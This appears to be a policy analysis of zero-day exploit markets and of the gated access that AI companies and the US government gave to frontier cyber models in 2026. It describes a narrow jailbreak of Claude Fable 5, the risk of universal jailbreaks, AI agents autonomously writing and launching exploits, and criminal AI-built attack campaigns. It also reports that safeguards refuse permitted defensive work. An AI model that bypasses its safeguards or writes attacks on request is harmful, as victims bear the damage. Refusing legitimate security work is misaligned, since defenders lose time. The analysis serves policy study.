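An agency that wants 20 exploits always available has to make 20/L new ones a year, where L is their average life in years. An agency that makes a new exploit for each of ten operations a year needs ten. Maintaining the stockpile takes fewer new exploits if they last more than two years on average. It takes about three a year if they last 6.9 years, and 80 if they last three months.

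Keeping spare exploits also stops working if exploits become short-lived. Ablon advised offensive organizations to retain a few vulnerabilities for each software package. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, the chance that at least one of three still works after a year is 99.8%. That chance falls to 75% if the average life is one year and 5% if it is three months. These figures assume that the agency loses its exploits independently, and they would be lower if it tended to lose several at once.

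If the lives of secret flaws have shortened as much as the 2026 reports suggest, agencies should store fewer exploits and spend more on the means of making them, including AI models, people who can guide and check those models, test devices, and partly finished links in exploit chains. This would extend what professional groups already did, since BUSBY bought only 4% of its vulnerabilities from outsiders. It also fits what Herr told CyberScoop in 2017, that agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or face closer scrutiny over them if rediscovery is common.

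Exploits can't always be made on demand. XBOW's six-day run came after months of preparation, and a search may find nothing for the one device an agency needs to enter. A military that has to act on the first day of a conflict can't wait to find out, so it has good reason to keep storing exploits for routers, industrial equipment and other products that owners seldom patch, where a flaw may still last for years.

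The case for storing phone and browser exploits is already weak. But an agency that makes them as needed instead of storing them will depend on continued access to a capable model.

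## Who buys exploits, and on what terms

Only a few governments can choose between storing exploits and making them. Everyone else has to rely on exploits that others have built, and which ones they can get depends on their skills and contacts as well as their budget.

The best-resourced buyers are a few states, including the United States and China, that employ their own exploit writers. These states also buy from contractors, which range from defense companies such as L3Harris to firms with a handful of researchers. A contractor that is missing one link of an exploit chain may in turn buy it from a broker. Governments that can't turn an exploit into a working operation buy finished spyware from commercial surveillance vendors. Criminals mostly buy whatever gives them cheap access to their targets.

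### Who used zero-days in 2025

The best public evidence on these buyers is Google's yearly count of zero-days that attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could link 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker.

| Attacker | Zero-days, 2025 | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | Phones and browsers |
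| State espionage groups | 15 | Network and security equipment |
| Criminals | 9 | Business software |
| Unknown | 48 | |

According to SecurityWeek, three of the 18 zero-days attributed to vendors and three of the 15 attributed to states are only probably theirs. Computer Weekly reports that Google firmly linked seven of the states' 15 to China and considered another three likely Chinese. Counting those three, Chinese groups account for two-thirds of the state total.

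Surveillance vendors accounted for more exploited zero-days than state groups did, for the first time since Google began tracking. A Google engineer told The Record that most of these vendors "primarily sell to nation-states" (*Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, 2026), so governments and their suppliers probably account for about 33 of the 42. The vendors' lead means that many governments that can't make zero-day exploits now use them, because vendors often sell what another Google analyst, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, called "turn-key solutions for the entire attack life cycle". It doesn't mean that the vendors are more capable than the big intelligence services.

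Spies and spyware customers also want different things. Of the 90 flaws, 43 were in enterprise technology, a record 48%, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Just over half of the state groups' zero-days were in such equipment, where flaws tend to stay usable for much longer than in phones. A state that wants to stay inside a network for years therefore gets more use out of one exploit than a spyware vendor, which has to keep replacing its phone exploits.

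Google can count only flaws that somebody caught in use and a maker then patched, so the most careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Charrier and colleagues suspect that browser zero-days fell to under 10% of the total partly because attackers hid them better. Most network equipment can't run the software that detects intruders, so zero-days there are probably undercounted too. The count for North Korean groups fell from five zero-days in 2024 to none in 2025, and outsiders can't tell whether the groups stopped or got better at hiding. The vendors' lead is also uncertain because 48 flaws are unattributed. If four of those belonged to state groups and none to vendors, the states would be ahead.

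The count also gives every flaw the same weight. A phone exploit chain that uses three flaws counts three times, so the vendors' 18 flaws would make only six chains if every chain were like that. By contrast, criminals used one or two flaws in Oracle's business software and then sent extortion emails to hundreds of organizations.

### What the United States pays for

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, compares in detail how the United States and China buy exploits. It draws on about 30 interviews, mostly with vendors, officials and analysts from the United States and its closest allies, so its evidence on American buying is stronger. Some interviewees sell exploits and stand to gain if Washington concludes that it buys too slowly and too little.

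The US government buys mostly through large contractors because they can meet its requirements. A company that bids directly needs audited accounts, compliance with federal security rules and often staff with security clearances. It also needs enough money to last the 6 to 18 months that a single exploit can take. Small firms still do much of the research, as subcontractors.

Each layer of middlemen adds to the price. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Ordinary commissions can't explain that markup, because at the 15–17% Shwartz's brokerage charged, it would take more than ten brokers in a row to multiply the price by 7.5. Some middlemen must be buying cheaply and reselling for whatever the customer will pay, or doing a lot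 of testing and engineering that the researcher hadn't done.

US agencies pay for stealth and reliability. A failed attempt can leave traces on the target, so an agency may have a third party measure how often an exploit fails. The product's maker may fix the flaw during testing, and the tester may be one of the seller's competitors.

Secrecy wastes money as well. Some agencies won't tell vendors which products they want to break into, so vendors sometimes build exploits that nobody buys. Others have bought a vendor's whole catalog to hide the one exploit they needed, though rising prices are probably making this rarer. Agencies can also be possessive about their suppliers. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that they sometimes avoid selling even unrelated products to a second agency for fear of upsetting the first.

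*From Chaos to Capability*, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus's report on an October 2025 meeting of thirty experts at Dartmouth College, puts US Cyber Command's budget for cyber weapon payloads at about $161 million in fiscal year 2025 and $99 million in 2026. At Crowdfense's advertised prices, $99 million would buy about 14 to 20 iPhone exploit chains. But many of the contracts pay for engineers' time, and the NSA and FBI buy separately.

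### What China does differently

In China, even city police forces buy hacking services. i-Soon, the contractor that sold access to email accounts for up to $75,000 each, listed more than 56 clients on its website, including provincial and municipal police bureaus. It found the targets, did the hacking and sold the stolen data. American contractors more often supply the tools and leave the hacking to the government, although DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus report that some also break into systems and hand over the access.

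Chinese contracts are shorter and pay less. The state is the dominant customer and uses that position to hold prices down, but it also gives contractors resources that help them through the gaps between sales. Small firms win work through personal connections as well as formal bids.

Chinese agencies also lose little when they are caught. American indictments and sanctions mostly fall on people who wouldn't have visited the United States and companies that wouldn't have done business there. The agencies can therefore accept methods that are easier to detect, including n-days, and keep using servers that Western companies have identified.

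DeSombre Bernsen's most important finding for AI comes from analysts, who told her that small, elite Chinese teams get a zero-day first and that the government passes it to weaker teams once others have discovered the flaw. In January 2021, a Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several more Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a patch on March 2. The next day, Chinese groups began using it on a massive scale.

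If an exploit costs $1 million and an agency retires it after ten operations, the agency pays $100,000 per operation. If other teams then use the same exploit in 90 more operations, the average falls to $10,000. Each later operation is worth less, because it is easier to detect and reaches only targets that haven't installed the patch, but it costs almost nothing extra. Google's data support this account. Charrier and colleagues see a growing number of separate Chinese groups exploiting flaws close to the date of disclosure, which suggests that the groups have become faster at building and sharing exploits.

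China also gets many flaws without buying them. In 2018 it effectively barred its hackers from foreign contests and required them to report any flaw they found in a domestic contest to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Chinese participation in Pwn2Own, a leading international hacking contest, dropped to zero. Its Chinese counterpart, the Tianfu Cup, sends entries straight to the ministry, which has used them against Uyghurs and other minorities. When an entry isn't a complete exploit chain, the ministry gives it to private firms to finish.

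Since 2021, companies operating in China have had to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, runs a flaw database that had 15 partner companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Researchers found in 2017 that the database delayed publishing reports useful for spying while the ministry used them.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
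| Main sellers | Large defense contractors, with small firms as subcontractors | Technology and security companies, and many small hacking firms |
| Contracts | Slow, often classified | Short, and local agencies can sign their own |
| What buyers care most about | Stealth and reliability | Getting access quickly |
| After others discover the flaw | Buyers tend to retire the exploit | More teams use it |
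| Role of big technology companies | Fix flaws and sue foreign spyware vendors | Supply flaws and staff to the state |

China's ten largest national hacking contests average more than 11,000 participants, while the largest US government-backed one draws about 2,000. These numbers measure how many people are in training. DeSombre Bernsen's sources think only a few hundred people in the world regularly produce zero-day exploits, and contest attendance is weak evidence of which country employs them.

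### Conditions besides price

A buyer with plenty of money can still fail to get an exploit. To sell to a government, sellers need a contract or an introduction to the right official, usually from a former government employee. Researchers without such contacts sell to middlemen, who may sell to other middlemen, until neither the researcher nor the final buyer knows who the other is.

Nationality matters because foreigners generally can't hold US security clearances, and some American customers informally restrict who may work on a contract even when it doesn't require a clearance. But DeSombre Bernsen's sources say foreigners' work often reaches these customers anyway, through extra layers of contractors. These restrictions seem to raise the price more than they reduce the supply, and they leave the buyer knowing less about where an exploit came from.

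Sellers differ in whom they will sell to. Thomas Lim, who founded the Singaporean exploit firm COSEINC, said publicly in 2014 that he would have no problem selling to the Chinese government. The United States put COSEINC on a trade blacklist in 2021. Other researchers sell only to governments they trust. This is difficult because foreign intelligence officers approach them at conferences and claim to work for the United States or its allies.

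Exploit buyers have to rely on a seller's reputation for much of the protection that contracts provide in other trades. If a second party turns out to have the same exploit, the buyer has only the seller's word that someone else found the flaw independently and the seller didn't sell it twice. AI makes this problem worse because, as independent discoveries become more common, it gets harder to tell honest sellers from dishonest ones.

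The buyer also has to be able to use the exploit. Some US agencies can build an operation around a single exploit, while others need a complete product that hides the technical details. A 2023 executive order limits which complete products agencies can use, barring commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the government or significant risks of misuse by foreign governments.

### Cheaper ways in

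Most intrusions don't involve a zero-day. Pesoli and colleagues cite the 2025 report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Among the cases in which Mandiant could tell how the attackers got in, exploits were the most common route, at 33%, compared with 16% for stolen credentials and 14% for deceptive emails. The 33% includes n-days, so the share that began with a zero-day was smaller.

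Suppose a criminal spends $10 per company on stolen passwords and deceptive emails, and one attempt in 50 succeeds. Each break-in then costs $500 on average. The $200,000 Exchange exploit offered for sale in 2026 would have to get the criminal into 400 companies to cost as little per break-in, even if it never failed. A criminal should therefore want an expensive zero-day mainly for attacking hundreds of victims at once, before the maker fixes the flaw. The Oracle extortion campaign fits this pattern.

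A spy who must get into a particular ministry can't reason this way, because getting in elsewhere doesn't help. If passwords and deception fail there, an exploit may be the only way in. But even governments often don't need one. Participants at the Dartmouth meeting said that trying stolen passwords or exploiting human error could often get similar results at minimal cost. Cyber Command has begun to budget for "low-equity" tools, meaning cheap ones it can accept losing, though they are a small part of its spending.

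AI improves cheap methods of attack as well as expensive zero-days. Cheaper zero-days still have to compete with n-day exploits, which a model can now attempt for about $25 each.

### Who has used AI so far

If AI capability spread the way exploits have, the states with the most resources would get it first, middle powers would buy it as a finished service, and criminals would use it for the cheapest attacks. Users would still need operational skill in addition to a model.

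In public reports, at least, criminals were ahead of states in using AI to develop zero-day exploits. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state hackers gain any breakthrough capability from AI. In May, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed attackers had developed with AI, and those attackers were criminals. State-linked groups were also using AI to work on exploits. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits. A group with suspected links to China used AI agents to look for flaws at a Japanese technology company. By September, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, another China-linked group had run its own model on hijacked cloud computers during intrusions at US medical facilities.

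This is fair evidence against the prediction for ordinary exploits, but weak evidence against it for the best ones. The criminals' exploit bypassed the second login step of a system administration tool, and it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. A phone exploit chain is far more advanced. An intelligence agency that had used AI to build one would have kept quiet, and Google might not find out for years.

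Buyers' budgets may also matter less than their buying habits. American agencies pay for exclusivity and long testing, which lose value when other people's models may find the same flaw within weeks. Chinese agencies already act fast, share exploits and keep using them after the patch, which suits the cheap, short-lived exploits that AI currently produces best. DeSombre Bernsen also found in 2025 that China's hacking contractors had close ties to its AI research institutions, while most American government money for AI in cybersecurity went to defense. This suggests that China will at first gain more from AI than its budget alone would predict. The United States could narrow the gap by changing how it buys, and because its in-house work is secret, public evidence may understate its capability.

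The prediction about middle powers is harder to test. The 2025 count shows that many governments buy finished spyware, but that is evidence about spyware, not AI. Governments buy finished products because they lack people who can use the parts, and AI makes that less of an obstacle. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that attackers have used free, open-source AI hacking tools against a US aerospace organization and targets across Asia. A government with a few competent staff might use such tools to get into office networks and pay a vendor only for phone exploits, which need constant replacing.

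The evidence on criminals fits the prediction best. ITPro reports that a criminal used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a password-stealing campaign in under six hours, and collected thousands of credentials. In the attack that Otto describes, a system of AI agents worked out what each of several software makers' patches had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit, with no human involved at any stage. The attackers wrote in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or a state. The victims appear to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to use a valuable zero-day on. Even the AI-made zero-day from May was for a mass attack, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

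Skill still limits what attackers get from AI, but less than it did. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with their zero-day. After the makers of PHP patched two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work. The automated attack left plenty of traces for investigators, but nobody had to guide it. Someone attacking thousands of websites can tolerate a model that leaves traces and often fails, but someone trying to stay hidden in one government network can't, so an experienced operator is still worth paying for there.

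Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may be giving more attackers access to zero-days, although defenders who search harder will also catch more of them. If Google's next breakdown by type of attacker shows criminals' share of attributed zero-days staying near 2025's 21%, existing buyers are probably just using more of them. A much larger share would mean that zero-days have become cheap enough for criminals who used to make do with stolen passwords.

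## Who is allowed to use the strongest cyber models

A few AI companies decide who may use the strongest cyber models, and in 2026 the US government began to take part in the decision. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to its best cyber model. For two weeks in June, no customer could use the newest version. By December, a bug hunter working alone could apply for access to the successor to the April model with a photo ID and a phone camera.

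### Fifty organizations, then two hundred

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it had no plans for a general release and gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners. Seven are technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two are security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), and the others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Anthropic offered members $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so had shared it evenly. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

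Most of these members make or protect software, so they had good reason to fix the flaws the model found. The highest bidder for an equivalent exploit would usually be a government that wanted the flaw to stay unpatched.

OpenAI took a broader approach. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organizations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for the highest tiers. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* describes a two-track plan that gives everyone a version with strong safeguards and vetted defenders one that refuses less. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that this would give access to organizations as small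 as a local water utility.

OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 cyber defenders from across the US government. It also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so that they could apply for access. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies.

The access tiers differ mostly in what the model will agree to do, not in how skilled it is. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained mainly to be more permissive and wasn't expected to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In its example, which uses an already public flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. The Trusted Access version wrote one but refused to try it on a live system, and GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do both.

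On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. ENISA therefore got the model about two months after the big American tech companies.

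### The June order

A week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient for such a model. Fable 5 blocks some risky cyber and biology requests and passes them to an older model. Glasswing members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas.

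The change was abrupt. In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all customers, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

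According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

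This account comes from a company that had just lost its two best products. The Commerce Department's public statements don't settle the technical dispute. One spokesman talked about safeguarding security and keeping America ahead. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

The cutoff also affected the National Security Agency. The NSA had been testing Mythos Preview even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards. ITPro reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple supported Anthropic's legal action against that label. All four were Glasswing launch partners, Amazon through its cloud business.

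Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. *The Economist*'s defense editor relayed a US official's account that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to test them, had been authorized to use Mythos only through Glasswing.

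Senator Mark Warner had said the NSA's director told him that Mythos got into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The same official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled test of internal networks. Whichever account is right, the NSA was using the model on its own systems, and the agency lost access to a version of it because of an order aimed at foreigners. An exploit the agency had bought would have stayed on its own computers.

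### Who got the models back first

On June 26, a Commerce Department letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The group included about 100 organizations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

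So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Officials evidently trusted a short list of American customers more than the safeguards on a model anyone could use. Yet The Free Press Journal reported that, according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

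The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). That limit lasted two months at most, because by August a GPT-5.6 model was public and XBOW had used it to break out of Chrome.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the main lesson was that the government had no established process for approving frontier models. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute and grounded in technical facts.

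### What applicants have to show

After June, Anthropic widened access in two ways. The first was to sell the model's output without giving customers direct access to the model. On August 21, it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can access the model directly and steer it toward harm, and that customers who receive only a finished patch can do much less damage.

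The second way was to let more people apply for direct access. On October 6, Anthropic combined Glasswing and an earlier scheme for security professionals into one program with three tiers, all of which include access to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the generally available models keep conservative safeguards that block most cyber work. The table gives the terms in force at the start of December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

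| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work permitted | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking suspected flaws | Authorized attacks on systems, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
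| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its registration details and attests that it has certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier.

Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this work professionally. A testing firm can show a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work for clients. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every Specialized application in depth,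 and the applicant must explain what work it can't do in the tier below.

Some of these checks are much firmer than others. Anthropic can verify an accreditation in a public registry, but for background checks on staff and control of devices it relies largely on the applicant's attestation. It enforces other rules automatically. For example, if a customer on Anthropic's developer platform goes over the user limit in one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until the number is back within the limit. Every tier bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

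OpenAI now calls its access tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, while Red is for approved organizations. GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer requests only for Red customers, and even they need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says a purchase or commercial agreement doesn't by itself guarantee access.

These programs matter most for work that the public models block. According to SecurityWeek, any customer could use Claude Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but the model blocked exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs. Vetted customers could get a version with those restrictions loosened.

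Anthropic's test scores also suggest that the safeguards matter more than the model's name. On a test of refinding known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with safeguards off scored 81.3%, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 78.3%. Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 89.6% and is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. A user who found a broad way around Fable 5.2's safeguards would therefore have the skill that the vetting is meant to control.

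### What access costs

AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Customers pay one rate for what the model reads and a higher one for what it writes. These are Anthropic's list prices per million tokens.

| Model | Who could use it | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, once free credits ran out | Glasswing members | $25 | $125 |
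| Fable 5.1, September | Anyone | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted customers | $8 | $40 |
| Mythos 5.2, fast mode | Vetted customers | $16 | $80 |

The September prices come from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A search that reads 100 million tokens and writes five million would cost $3,125 at the April price and $1,000 with Mythos 5.2. Long searches can cost less than this, because Anthropic charges less when a model rereads material it has already processed, and it cut that charge by 75% in September.

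The vetted model cost less in November than the public one had in September, so restricted access carries no obvious premium. In the exploit trade, by contrast, the Fortinet seller asked twice the price to sell to only one buyer.

### Compared with buying an exploit

In both markets, a buyer with enough money can still be turned away. The best exploits and the best cyber models each come from a few sellers, who want to know who the customer is. Exploit sales often depend on an introduction to the right official. Similarly, organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

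Nationality also affects who gets access in both trades. In June the US government made nationality the test for using Mythos 5, much as security clearances keep foreigners out of many exploit contracts. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists an applicant's legal environment as a possible reason for refusal, along with the risk that somebody could divert the applicant's access or force the applicant to share it. This would probably weigh against a company in a country such as China, where firms must report the flaws they find to the government.

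Unlike an exploit, a model doesn't lose its value when many people use it, so its seller has much less reason than an exploit broker to limit the number of customers. More than 200 companies and governments had access to Mythos Preview by June. The main limits on who got access were Anthropic's capacity to vet people, its judgment of the risk and the wishes of the US government.

The seller of a model can also watch what its customers do. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default, though eligible customers with an existing exemption can keep it from storing theirs. People review some of the requests its automated checks flag, and if Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can withdraw access at its sole discretion. An exploit broker can stop sending updates and support, but can't see how a customer uses the exploit or take back the code.

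Resale rules differ too. Exploits often pass through several middlemen before reaching an agency, while OpenAI forbids trusted-access customers to resell or pass on their access. Anthropic approves some services for outside clients, case by case, on condition that the clients never prompt the model themselves. These clients are a little like spyware customers who use a vendor's exploits without handling them, except that the approved services are for defense.

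The exploit market would have been a good guide to Washington's influence over the AI sellers in 2026 but a poor one to the order in which they served customers, which is the biggest difference between the two markets. Under its October rules, Anthropic says it will be more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies, because it considers capabilities more likely to be passed on or repurposed there. Such agencies are the exploit brokers' best customers. The NSA did get Mythos early, but at least part of its access came through a defensive program whose other members were mostly companies.

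### The case for holding models back

Anthropic's main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models as good as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. An Anthropic blog post that leaked before the launch, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, predicted models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access" program and urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk.

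The length of the head start depends on which rival models we count. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's attack skills within weeks, but OpenAI also vets its customers. AISI found that open-weight models, which nobody controls, trail closed ones by four to seven months. As a rough estimate based on that lag, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026.

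Open-weight developers could take longer to catch up. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly on tests of exploit building. If they follow the old trend without making the same jump, open-weight developers would catch up after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. That is enough time to fix many flaws in a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but very little for a water company whose equipment rarely gets patches.

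Restricting access probably hinders attackers more than it hinders the defenders left off the list. Earlier models could already find flaws well, so both groups mainly lack Mythos's skill at writing exploits. Defenders can write patches without that skill, though a working exploit helps them see which flaws are urgent.

All of this assumes that defenders use the extra time. Anthropic (2026) conceded on October 8 that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. It responded by offering engineers and models to critical infrastructure operators, and free scans to open-source projects. This weakens the case for starting mainly with large technology companies, since a power utility may have needed the extra months more than Google did.

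### The case against

The most common complaint is that selective access favors companies that are already strong. A small security firm outside Glasswing had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had a tool it couldn't buy. Axios called the AI companies "kingmakers" for this reason, and noted that selective access also lets them earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely.

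Anthropic says it chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. That is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but a test based on 100 million people affected will nearly always select big organizations. Starting in the spring, Anthropic also ran a program that smaller organizations could apply to join. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described the program's first group of members as tiny and named three companies. The program didn't include Mythos at that point.

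The complaint is much weaker now that individuals can apply for Mythos 5.2 and expect an answer in two days. It still partly holds because the most permissive tiers require staff, certificates and a record of past work. Selling Mythos through partners' products also strengthens those partners, since a hospital that can't pass the vetting has to buy the results from a partner that has.

Foreign dependence is a more serious problem. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cyber and technology sectors after the June cutoff. The order applied equally to allied and hostile governments, and when access to Mythos 5 was restored, it went to American organizations. Having two suppliers would have offered limited protection, because Washington asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 at around the same time.

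Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, in the US and abroad. But the US government takes part in every review for Anthropic's most permissive tier, so a European grid operator probably needs US consent to test its own systems at that level. A foreign agency can depend more on an exploit it already owns or an open-weight model on its own hardware, even if these are less capable.

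Critics can also argue that the gates are too weak to justify these burdens. Anthropic doubts that any company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. It replies that narrow jailbreaks unlock little, that universal ones should be very expensive to produce, and that monitoring can catch people who use them. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's release found no universal jailbreak. This is decent evidence that the safeguards raise an attacker's costs, but it doesn't cover people who reach the models through stolen or resold accounts.

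OpenAI limited its own cyber model after disparaging Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline from the end of April quoted by AppSec Santa. By December, the two companies had very similar policies, with a safeguarded model for everyone and less restricted ones for people who pass a check.

Tighter restrictions would also hinder defenders, because the same safeguards block legitimate work. An Anthropic product manager told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that some legitimate security tasks would be diverted to the older model. According to Anthropic's current rules, even approved customers should expect some refusals of permitted work. Attackers can remove refusals entirely from an open-weight model, so defenders who are wrongly refused lose part of the head start that the safeguards were meant to give them.

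## How restricted exploits and models reach others

Customers whom a seller turns away can still get the product by other routes. Exploits that governments paid to keep secret have reached rival spies and criminals through staff, thieves, resellers and victims who studied the attacks on them. AI models have begun to spread in similar ways. Some developers also publish models that are only months behind the best, which is a route that exploits never had.

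### How secret exploits got out

Checks on customers couldn't have stopped Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold his employer's exploit components to the Russian broker Operation Zero. According to the Justice Department, Williams admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times what he received. In a second release, the department says he kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the theft. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, Operation Zero resold the components to "at least one unauthorized user".

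Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA hacking tools they published. The most dangerous tool, EternalBlue, attacked a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on March 14, 2017, a month before the group published the tool on April 14. WannaCry, a program that locks up files and demands a ransom, began using EternalBlue to spread on May 12, 28 days after publication, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments blame North Korea, which would have got the tool for free. NotPetya, which they blame on the Russian military, followed on June 27 and did damage that the White House put at $10 billion. The attacks worked because many owners still hadn't installed the patch.

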